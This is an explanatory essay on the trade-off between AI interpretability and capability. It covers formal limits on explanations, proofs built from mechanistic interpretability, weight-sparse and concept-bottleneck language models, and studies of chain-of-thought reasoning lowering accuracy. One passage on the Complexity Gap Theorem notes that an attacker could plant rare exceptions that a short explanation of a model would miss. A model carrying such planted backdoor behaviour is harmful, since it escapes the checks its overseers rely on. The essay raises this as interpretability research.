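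Cheng also tries to rule out help from machines, arguing that a model can't explain itself because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove every true statement. It doesn't prevent self-description, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained the model, someone would then have to explain the larger system. That doesn't follow, because people can test the explanation against the model without explaining the system that produced the explanation.

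Even a sound proof that no readable description can capture some of a model's behaviour would not show that this behaviour is valuable. It could be the model's judgement of a legal argument or its handling of misspelled web addresses. In the modular-addition network, the part of the scores that the formula left out was slightly harmful. Written rules can also be valuable, such as those doctors use to avoid combining drugs that interact badly. Cheng might define "valuable" as whatever language models can do that expert systems could not, but that would make the conclusion true by definition, and only about the rules in those older systems.

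### Coupling and quantity

Cheng's explanation of why skill can't be put into words is more interesting than the proof. Cheng thinks the obstacle is structural and that more time or paper would not remove it, whereas Collins thought a cyclist can't use the physics of balance because nobody can calculate fast enough. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text about 2,300 years old. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the thickness and wear of his blade, the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle, the force he applies and the individual ox. The best value of each depends on all the others. Cheng, drawing on Smolensky and Dreyfus, calls this continuous coupling and says no set of discrete rules can capture it.

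Coupling makes rules harder to write because it increases the number needed. Suppose we divide each of Cook Ding's seven factors into ten levels. If each factor affected the cut separately, a table of 70 entries would be enough, and an apprentice could learn it. If the effect of each factor depends on the other six, the table needs an entry for each of ten million combinations, more than an apprentice could ever read. Agronomists had the same problem with four crops in one field.

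A formula can also be far shorter than a table. Newton's laws fit on a page, and they describe planets that all pull on one another continuously. The formula y = x² consists of a few separate symbols and gives the exact value of y for every x. It doesn't fit Cheng's account, which counts mathematical formulas among our discrete tools and compares using them to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, where the copy can get closer to the painting but never become it. Whether a skill has a formula as short as Newton's depends on the skill.

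Continuity does not seem to be what makes networks opaque, either. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), Stephen Wolfram rounded a network's weights to a limited set of values and found that it still worked. He then built systems from cells with only a few possible states, changed them at random and kept the changes that did no harm. After 50,000 attempted changes, one of these discrete systems came close to computing the numerical function he wanted, but he could not see how it worked.

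### The Complexity Gap Theorem

A better formal argument compares the length of an explanation with the complexity of what it explains. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function on every input. The Complexity Gap Theorem says:

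If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

The constant c depends only on the computer that runs the programs. The proof is short. If g gave the same output as f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) would be at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is true, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K. K measures the complexity of a model's behaviour, which may be much less than the size of its file. For example, a network that adds two numbers without error may have hundreds of thousands of weights, but a one-line program can do the same thing. So the theorem doesn't imply that an explanation must be as long as the list of weights. No general method can calculate K, so nobody can establish how much shorter than its weights a large model's best explanation could be.

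The theorem also doesn't establish which inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how many. For example, a model might classify strings of 100 ones and zeros by whether the number of ones is even, except for 1,000 randomly chosen strings, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes about 90,000 bits, so the simple rule is far shorter than any complete description of the model. As the theorem requires, the rule is sometimes wrong about what the model does, but only on fewer than one in 10²⁷ of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible strings. Those errors would hardly matter if the exceptions were glitches, but they could matter enormously if an attacker had planted them and knew the list.

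Rao also derives a minimum size for the worst error, but it is only the smallest amount by which an answer could differ from the model's. If the answers are yes or no, this guarantees only one wrong answer somewhere, and if they can take any value on a continuous scale, the minimum is zero.

Another of Rao's results shows how quickly explanations could grow. Take a function with d inputs between 0 and 1 whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance. One can describe it to within an error of δ by cutting the space of inputs into small boxes and recording one value for each. The length of this description grows roughly as

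(L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ)

Seven inputs, each cut into ten slices, give ten million boxes, as in Cook Ding's table. This is an upper limit. A function that averages its inputs is just as smooth but has a very short description. Local explanations can also be shorter. Within a distance of δ/L from any one input, all the model's answers are within δ of its answer to that input, so a single number describes the whole neighbourhood to within δ.

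Rao uses results like these to argue that no regulator can get unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error all at once. Some possible models are irregular enough to make this true, but a one-sentence explanation of the model with 1,000 exceptions has a negligible average error. The theorem doesn't show which kind of model a regulator is dealing with, so the regulator would have to find that out some other way.

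Cheng cites Rao's theorem and says that it establishes only a trade-off, whereas the expert-systems argument equates the unexplainable part with the valuable part. The second claim is stronger, but Cheng's argument supports it less well than Rao's proof supports the theorem.

### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram reaches a conclusion similar to Cheng's by a different argument. He calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find out what it will do than to carry out every step. Wiles, in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*, distinguishes this from the length of a description. For example, a rule that changes the colours of a row of cells based on their neighbours may take one line to write, yet finding the millionth row may require computing all the rows before it. A long table of random numbers has no short description, but one can look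 up any entry at once.

Wolfram thinks that training finds whatever complicated process happens to give the right results. If we insisted that machine learning be understandable, he argues, we would confine it to reducible processes and probably lose its successes so far. His evidence comes mostly from small systems he could draw. In one, each cell followed one of two rules, and he wanted a pattern to survive for exactly 50 steps. He easily found many arrangements that did this by making random changes, and most of them had no mechanism he could identify.

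Yet he also built an arrangement by hand that used the second rule in just one well-chosen place. It met the same goal just as well, and anyone could see why, but the random search would normally miss it. In this case, the illegibility came from the search method, not the task. So the fact that training finds opaque solutions doesn't imply that only opaque solutions work, though this example doesn't show that readable ones exist for translation or conversation.

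Failing to see a mechanism in a diagram is also weak evidence that there is none. Wolfram expects these processes to be irreducible but does not prove it. He also allows for an "important loophole", because irreducible systems always contain pockets of reducibility, where simple laws hold. For example, it may be hopeless to follow each molecule in a gas, but pressure and temperature obey short formulas. He doubts that the pockets in a neural network will be the ones we care about, but researchers can investigate that.

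### What a partial explanation can prove

A partial explanation can still support a guarantee. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks direct most of their attention to the largest number and copy it. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

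There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of the network's structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumed the worst-case order for those numbers. This took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly a four-millionth of the work, and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent. Proofs that used more of that knowledge took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed only about 70 percent.

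The guarantee weakens because a proof must assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. This assumption also makes the proof a strict test of the explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for judging accuracy and simplicity together. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare different explanations of networks that learn operations such as combining rotations. The paper's new explanation gave shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier ones, and for a substantial fraction of the networks the guarantee came close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the older explanation of modular addition to a step it had left unexplained.

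In larger networks, worst-case errors grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the bound

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the most that layer can multiply a difference by (not Kolmogorov complexity), and tₗ is the new error that the description adds at that layer. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.001 could grow to more than 1,000 after 20 layers, even if the description added no new error. In practice, errors often cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they do.

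*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to produce such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one dictionary for many layers. The bounds are informative for a single block of neurons but not yet for a whole model, partly because many features act on the same neuron. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10 percent of the performance that its full reconstruction had recovered. A crosscoder trained to avoid such overlaps retained 63 percent. This training changed only the dictionary, so it improved the description without affecting the model's performance.

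Other guarantees cover only some of a model's inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in image-recognition networks and proves that they agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. This result is hard to reconcile with Cheng's claim that finite descriptions can't capture continuous systems, at least within that region.

All these examples are easier than the skills Cheng has in mind. Picking the largest number is easy to define, but nobody has an exact definition of a good translation. Gross and colleagues point out that their method extends with little work from accuracy to prediction loss, so one could in principle prove that a model predicts a collection of texts well without defining good writing. Such a proof would not show which of the model's abilities produced the result.

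Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have given up certainty to get better estimates. They conjecture that one can estimate a network's properties from its structure at least as well as by running it on random inputs. *Low probability estimation* also describes this principle. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a test on simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method estimated their average output from the weights, without running them, and in some cases matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the chance of events too rare for sampling to find.

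These networks had random weights and no skill. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained two-layer networks, but training creates patterns that the method for random networks ignores. ARC has not yet found a general way to identify which of these patterns matter.

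## What does it cost to train a network to be readable?

Descriptions of trained networks still miss much of their skill, so some researchers constrain a network while it learns to make it easier to describe fully. Barez and colleagues list several ways to do this, which restrict a network's features, weights or attention, or replace its basic operations. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such constraints must reduce accuracy.

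### Many good models, some of them readable

The best-known argument that readable models need not be less accurate comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In 2019 she argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Usually a great many different models predict about equally well on the same problem, and if they are numerous and varied enough, a person can probably read some of them.

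Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. It contains every model f whose loss is within a small tolerance t of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(best) + t

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites Semenova and colleagues' finding that these sets are large in practice and contain models with quite different structures.

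The argument is most convincing for tables of data. A bank might predict which borrowers will fall behind from a table with forty columns. Salary, rent and savings overlap, so a model can leave one out and lose almost no accuracy. Much of what decides the outcome, such as an illness next year, is not in the table, so a complicated model gains little over a simple one. People also defined the columns in advance, so a short list of rules about them is easy to follow. The diagnostic program DXplain did about as well as GPT-4 under similar conditions, because doctors had already turned each case into a list of findings.

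Text doesn't come in columns like these, so a readable language model has to build its own meaningful quantities before it can apply any rule to them. The word "bank", for example, means little until a network has combined it with the words around it. A large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee a readable model either. Engineers can train the same language model from a thousand random starting points and get a thousand different sets of weights, none of which anyone can read. Rudin's argument is a good reason to look for a readable language model, but engineers would have to build one to find out how much performance, if any, it gives up.

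### Removing almost all the connections

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to make models readable by setting nearly all their weights to zero. A neuron with only a few connections can read from and write to only a few places, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. After each training step, their program kept the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models learned from Python code that other language models had written.

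To measure readability, Gao and colleagues created 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

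The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed, so the rest of the network did not contain a spare copy of the skill.

### How the model closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron or a channel that carries numbers between parts of the network, and an edge is a nonzero weight.

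Two neurons near the start of the network do the first step. One becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, marking where the quotation began. The other distinguishes the two kinds of mark by becoming positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.

The second step uses attention to carry this information forward. Each earlier token i has a key kᵢ, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is what gets carried forward. The current token has a query q. The share of attention that token i receives is

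e^(qkᵢ) / (e^(qk₁) + e^(qk₂) + …)

In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value, while the query is nearly constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1 and there are 20 earlier tokens, with a key of 8 for the opening quotation mark and 0 for the rest. The mark then receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 19) of the attention, or 99.4 percent. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, about +0.99 or −0.99 reaches the end of the line. The model predicts a closing double mark if this number is positive and a closing single mark if it is negative.

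A programmer would write something close to this mechanism, which finds the opening quotation mark and copies its type. Python's rule for quotation marks was never tacit, so the example shows only that training under this constraint can produce a mechanism as plain as the rule.

A second circuit works more like a rule of thumb. It decides whether a list sits inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, rather than counting brackets, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did so when Gao and colleagues tested it on long lists. A stray bracket in a comment also made it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Dense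 models of similar ability failed on long lists too, so the sparse training had exposed a shortcut that ordinary training also finds.

These examples are more favourable than average. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might trace it without knowing the task in advance. The bracket circuit, together with the pieces they left out of its diagram, has about 1,500. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. The circuits also did worse on a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit take values from other passages instead of being fixed at their averages.

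### The price in computation

At a given total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but raised the loss, while widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. One reason is that each neuron then has fewer connections. Another is that the positions of the nonzero weights also store information. A million nonzero weights can be placed among ten million positions in about 2 to the power of 4.7 million ways, so their placement can hold about 4.7 million bits. With a billion positions, it can hold about 11.4 million. Widening also helped in the three-feature example, where a third neuron made the layer readable and removed its errors.

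But even though nearly all of the extra width consists of zeros, Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of comparable ability. Much of the difficulty comes from hardware, because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered at random don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and only about 60 trillion of any other kind. Better software would help, and the training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring, however, so Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

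The sparse models and dense models found largely the same tokens hard to predict, and the match was about as close as between two dense models with different random starts. If sparsity had wiped out one kind of skill and spared the rest, the match should have been worse. This penalty is therefore not evidence that sparse networks are unable to learn some particular skill, though a rare skill could disappear without affecting the match much. But every developer has a limited computing budget, so users of a readable model lose skills that a dense model trained for the same money would have had.

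Readability also seems to get harder to preserve as skill grows. When Gao and colleagues trained on more text, the loss fell but the circuits generally became larger. They could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Cheng concludes that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Gao and colleagues raise the same possibility, but as a pessimistic guess.

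### Reading a dense model through a sparse one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They connected the sparse model to an already trained dense model at every layer, using translators they call bridges. One half of each bridge turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other half turns them back. Training rewarded the sparse model for good predictions when a calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

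They then changed one channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both models had just four layers, so this is an early result, but the approach avoids the main drawback of sparse training because the dense model keeps its weights and skill, and the sparse model is used only to describe it. Describing a leading model in full would still take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse companions for narrow subjects such as deception.

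Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested readability without choosing a task first. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to pick out those places. To score a function, they restored the weight only at the places it picked out, and then only at all the other places. For a function to count as good, the first restoration had to recover at least three-quarters of the lost performance, and the second at most a quarter.

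In Gao and colleagues' model, the description "the current token is *import* or *from*" worked for one weight. A neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, several of which dealt with numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits. On fresh text, 15 percent of the model's nonzero weights reliably had a description that worked. The figure was 9.6 percent in another sparse model, 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same design, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

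Sparse training makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the weights that do anything still lack a description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as trivially interpretable, and so conclude that the great majority of weights have explanations. By that measure, a network with 99 percent of its weights at zero would count as mostly explained even if nobody understood the other 1 percent. The functions they used as descriptions could refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings, so some weights may have failed because the descriptions were too crude. Even a successful description shows only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

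### Naming the concepts in advance

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, left the weights dense and tried to make the model's last step readable. They used a much older idea called a concept bottleneck, in which a network first scores a list of concepts that people have named, such as "wing colour" for a bird, and then predicts from those scores alone.

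A strict bottleneck loses whatever the list leaves out. Suppose the list includes "capital cities" and "European geography" but nothing that separates France from Italy. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" then get the same scores, so the model has to make the same prediction for both. If the two sentences are equally common, its best option is to give Paris and Rome a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69 on a word that an ordinary model predicts almost perfectly. The timber tables similarly could not distinguish two forests with the same volume of saleable wood.

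Madsen and colleagues therefore needed a very long list. A language model labelled 44 million passages with short phrases, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident", and a language model named each coherent group and helped merge duplicates. This left 33,732 named concepts. Eight people rated possible names for 34 of them on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written each name. The language model's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The concepts themselves were less clear. When people saw only a concept's most typical words, they found a clearly recognisable idea in 55 percent of cases.

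The company's main model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion weights. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it learned to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Just before it chooses a word, a concept module splits the network's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The first part adds up the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by its score. The second does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The residual is what these two parts don't reproduce. Since the last step of a language model is a weighted sum, the score of each possible word splits exactly into the same three parts. A user can see how much "capital cities" contributed to the score of "Paris", and can strengthen or weaken a concept.

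Training combines the ordinary word-prediction loss with three others. One rewards the model for detecting the named concepts. The labels apply to whole passages, so if a concept's scores at the hidden words of a passage are k₁, k₂ and so on, the model's estimate that it appears somewhere among them is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Three words with scores of 0.5 therefore give an estimate of 0.875. Another loss trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the correct named concepts leave out, and the last loss discourages the named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information.

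### A fixed cost or a growing one?

The concept module accounts for only about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's weights. A small cost at this size would mean little if it grew with the model, so Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module. They tried two designs, a diffusion model and an ordinary next-word model. At each of four levels of computation they trained several sizes and found the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve to these results,

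L = a / Cᵇ

where C is the amount of computation, and a larger b means that the loss falls faster. A second formula estimated the loss that each design would approach with unlimited size and data.

| Design | b | Estimated lowest loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word, ordinary | 0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-word, with concepts | 0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, ordinary | 0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
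| Diffusion, with concepts | 0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small, fixed offset, but a change in b means the gap between readable and ordinary models varies with computation. If these values were right, a thousandfold increase in computation would cut the readable next-word model's loss by 7 percent more than the ordinary model's, and the readable diffusion model's by 12 percent more, so readable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

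Madsen and colleagues themselves give a more mundane explanation. Their concept list is the same length for every model, so the module takes up about 89 percent of the weights in the smallest one. This handicap raises the loss of the small readable models and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. Nobody knows what b would be without it. The results are compatible with a penalty for readability that stays the same or shrinks, and also with one that starts to grow once the module is a negligible part of the model. The intervals in the table don't narrow this down much, since the last one includes almost any plausible value.

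The tests also span a narrower range of computation than the "three orders of magnitude" that Madsen and colleagues describe. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and the smaller readable ones used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰. Together they span about a fiftyfold range, but the two kinds overlap over only about a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used far more, at 7.6 × 10²² operations, but it has no matching ordinary model for comparison.

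The larger readable model had a loss of 2.72, against a forecast of 2.61 based on the smaller readable models. That is fairly close for such a long extrapolation. The loss may have exceeded the forecast because readability hurts performance more in larger models. But the cause could equally be the different mix of training text, or a stage of training in which the program hid too many words at once, a mistake that Madsen and colleagues later corrected.

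The benchmark results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven tests. That was about 11 percent below the 57.8 percent average of six open models of similar size, but those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six tests, 26 percent below the 45.4 percent average of five comparable models. The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, so they don't include the best small models of 2026.

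Steerling beat two of the older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, on the first set of tests. Most of its lead came from school arithmetic problems, and the later part of its training had included a large amount of mathematics. Without that test, it falls slightly behind both. It had the lowest score of all seven models on HellaSwag, which involves predicting how a description of an everyday scene continues, and on WinoGrande, which involves working out what an ambiguous word refers to. These tests are closer to Scott's practical knowledge than the others are. The concept module may have displaced the skills that are hardest to name, but Steerling also had different training text and less computation, which could also explain the low scores. LLaDA, a diffusion model with no concept module, did almost as badly on HellaSwag, though much better on WinoGrande.

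Training an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on the same text would separate these explanations, but it would be expensive, since the main stage of Steerling's training took about 161,000 hours of chip time. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result because it offers Steerling to customers through a product called Clarity. But it has released the model, so others can repeat the benchmark tests and examine the concepts.

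### What remains unread

The residual helps explain why Steerling loses little performance. It is defined as the difference between h and the two sets of concepts, so the three parts add up to h. The module therefore blocks no information from reaching the last step when the finished model runs. One could split any language model's activations this way without changing its answers.

Any loss of skill must come from training. Madsen and colleagues randomly deleted parts of the residual during training, 10 percent at first and later 30 percent, so that the model could not rely completely on the residual. They also trained the model to detect the named concepts, which affects the whole network. But during the main stage of training, the other two concept losses adjusted only the unnamed concepts. In that respect, the unnamed part is much like a sparse autoencoder trained alongside the model.

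Steerling's developers considered removing the residual, which would have made every prediction pass through the concepts, named or unnamed. They kept it because removing it made the model much less capable in trial runs with about a billion weights. This is the clearest evidence that some of Steerling's ability depends on a part that nobody has described, at least with this module and this amount of training.

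To measure how much each prediction owes to the concepts, Madsen and colleagues compare the sizes of the three contributions to a word's score and ignore their signs:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The concepts' average share was 87.6 percent before instruction training and 89.3 percent after it, which leaves 11 to 12 percent for the residual. These figures can understate the residual's importance, because large contributions may cancel out. If the named concepts add 5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 90 percent, but removing the residual would halve the final score from 2 to 1.

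The measure also combines the named and unnamed concepts, so it can't show how much of a prediction people can read. A model that used none of the 33,732 named concepts and put everything through the unnamed ones could still score 0.9. Steerling uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each word, but these limits don't show how much each set contributes. A better test would remove the residual, then the unnamed concepts as well, and record the loss each time. The increase in loss from the second step would show how much the model depends on distinctions missing from the list of names.

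Even the named part is only partly readable. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, which a user who looked only at the name would miss. To check the names, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each one with the words its concept made most likely. Before instruction training, the average score was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the words are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit. Instruction training raised the average slightly, to 3.81, but nearly doubled the measured overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, which makes it harder to tell which of them is responsible for a prediction.

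Most of the model lies below the concept module, in an ordinary dense network that determines which concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to explain this network. The module can show that "capital cities" helped to produce "Paris", but not how the network recognised that the sentence was about capital cities. The concepts appear as separate items in a sum, but they have already affected one another in the network below. This is probably the main reason why the two projects report such different penalties for readability. Gao and colleagues tried to make every step of the calculation simple enough to follow, while Guide Labs labelled only the end of the calculation and left the rest almost as complicated as before.

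## Does putting its reasoning into words make a model worse?

A developer can also make a model more legible without constraining its internals, by having it write out its reasoning. The model may use this writing itself, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, or a person or program may use it to check the answer. Either use could make the model worse, because reasoning in words might interfere with a skill that is hard to put into words, and a checker that accepts only what it can follow might reject correct answers.

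### Verbal overshadowing

In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler found that describing a face can make people worse at identifying it. They showed volunteers a video of a bank robbery, then had some write a description of the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The usual explanation of this effect, verbal overshadowing, is that people tell faces apart by fine differences they have no words for, and describing a face shifts their attention to the coarse features they can name.

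Laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment in 2014. Alogna and colleagues reported a gap of 16 points when people wrote the description just before the line-up, but only 4 points when they wrote it 20 minutes earlier. The effect is therefore real but smaller than first reported. It also seems to fade, which suggests that describing a face temporarily interferes with recognising it rather than erasing the memory.

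Talking through a problem does much less harm. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while they tried to make 24 from four given numbers. They solved 49 percent of the puzzles and were about seven seconds slower than a silent group, which solved 53 percent of the same puzzles. The difference in the share solved could be chance. Both groups found the same puzzles hard. Wurgaft and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 94 studies that found no sign that thinking aloud changes what people do. People probably do arithmetic partly in words already, so saying the words aloud interferes little.

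### Grammars, faces and number plates

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether models have the same weakness. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or explain, and ran models from that year on them with and without a chain of thought.

One task used artificial grammars, each of which is like a small railway map with a letter on each stretch of track. A string of letters is valid if it spells out a route from start to end. People who have seen enough examples can often tell valid strings from invalid ones without being able to give the rules. Liu and colleagues made 100 of these grammars. For each, they showed the models 15 valid strings and asked whether 44 new ones were valid. They had made half of the new strings invalid by changing a letter, so guessing would score 50 percent.

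| Model | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

The drop people usually quote from this work, 36.3 points, is larger but compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, scored 57.7 percent on a sample of the problems, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0 percent on the same sample. Other differences between the models could explain part of that gap, so GPT-4o's own fall of 23 points is cleaner evidence.

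The second task adapted the original face experiment for models that can process images. Each problem showed one face and then five candidates, all with the same race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so describing those traits could not tell them apart. All six models did worse with a chain of thought. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0 to 51.2 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 97.8 to 94.8. Two of the six scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing, both with and without a chain of thought, so their losses are weak evidence.

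The third task comes closest to Scott's contrast between general rules and local knowledge. A model had to sort ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess, and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. One feature predicted the class of eight of the ten vehicles. The number plate identified each vehicle, so a model that remembered the feedback could get all ten. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. With the chain of thought, it kept applying the general rule and stayed at about eight out of ten, although the correct answers were in the conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.3 passes when it answered directly and 6.4 with a chain of thought.

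On the other three tasks, written reasoning did no consistent harm. On one set of statement pairs, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53 to 94 percent, though Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a few points. In another task, models had to choose how much water to put in an empty cup so that the water would reach its rim at the same tilt as in a second cup. Written reasoning made no significant difference to their answers. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of good and bad points. People do badly at this when the list overloads their memory, but a model can look back at the whole list.

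Liu and colleagues chose tasks where they expected chain of thought to do harm, so their results show where it can fail but are little guide to how often it does. In two of the three tasks where it did harm, the skill can be put into words. The grammar can be drawn as a map with six stations. The vehicle task has a one-sentence solution, and when the researchers firmly told the models to match the number plates, the models did as well with a chain of thought as without it. Their default reasoning had been wrong, even though better reasoning could be put into words. Faces are the best candidate for a skill that can't be.

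The models didn't lose any skill in these tests, because a prompt doesn't change their weights. Asking GPT-4o for a direct answer immediately restored its better performance.

### Do newer models still show it?

The models in that study date from 2024, and only o1-preview had been trained to reason at length. Developers have since trained their leading models heavily to do so. The later evidence shows that reasoning can still lower accuracy, but it comes from other tasks, so it can't show whether a 2026 model would still have trouble with the grammars.

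*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 trick questions that people find easy. One asks whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 70.7 to 74.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3 to 80.3. But it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics, and Opus 4.6's by 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word.

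These losses are weaker evidence than they look, because each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs of each question but also reports 300 responses to 100 questions, which implies three runs, and the published percentages fit three. With three runs, a loss of 26.7 points is four answers out of fifteen, which two awkward questions could produce. The gains by category are just as uncertain, but the largest ones for both models, 26.7 and 33.3 points, came on questions about what somebody really wants. If putting reasoning into words harmed practical judgement, one would expect losses on those questions.

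Some of the newer losses have nothing to do with tacit skill. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, did worse at letter-by-letter tasks, such as recognising palindromes, when its thinking mode was on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off. The rule for a palindrome is explicit, so the loss probably occurs because writing a long text gives a model more chances to make a mistake on a task it already does almost perfectly.

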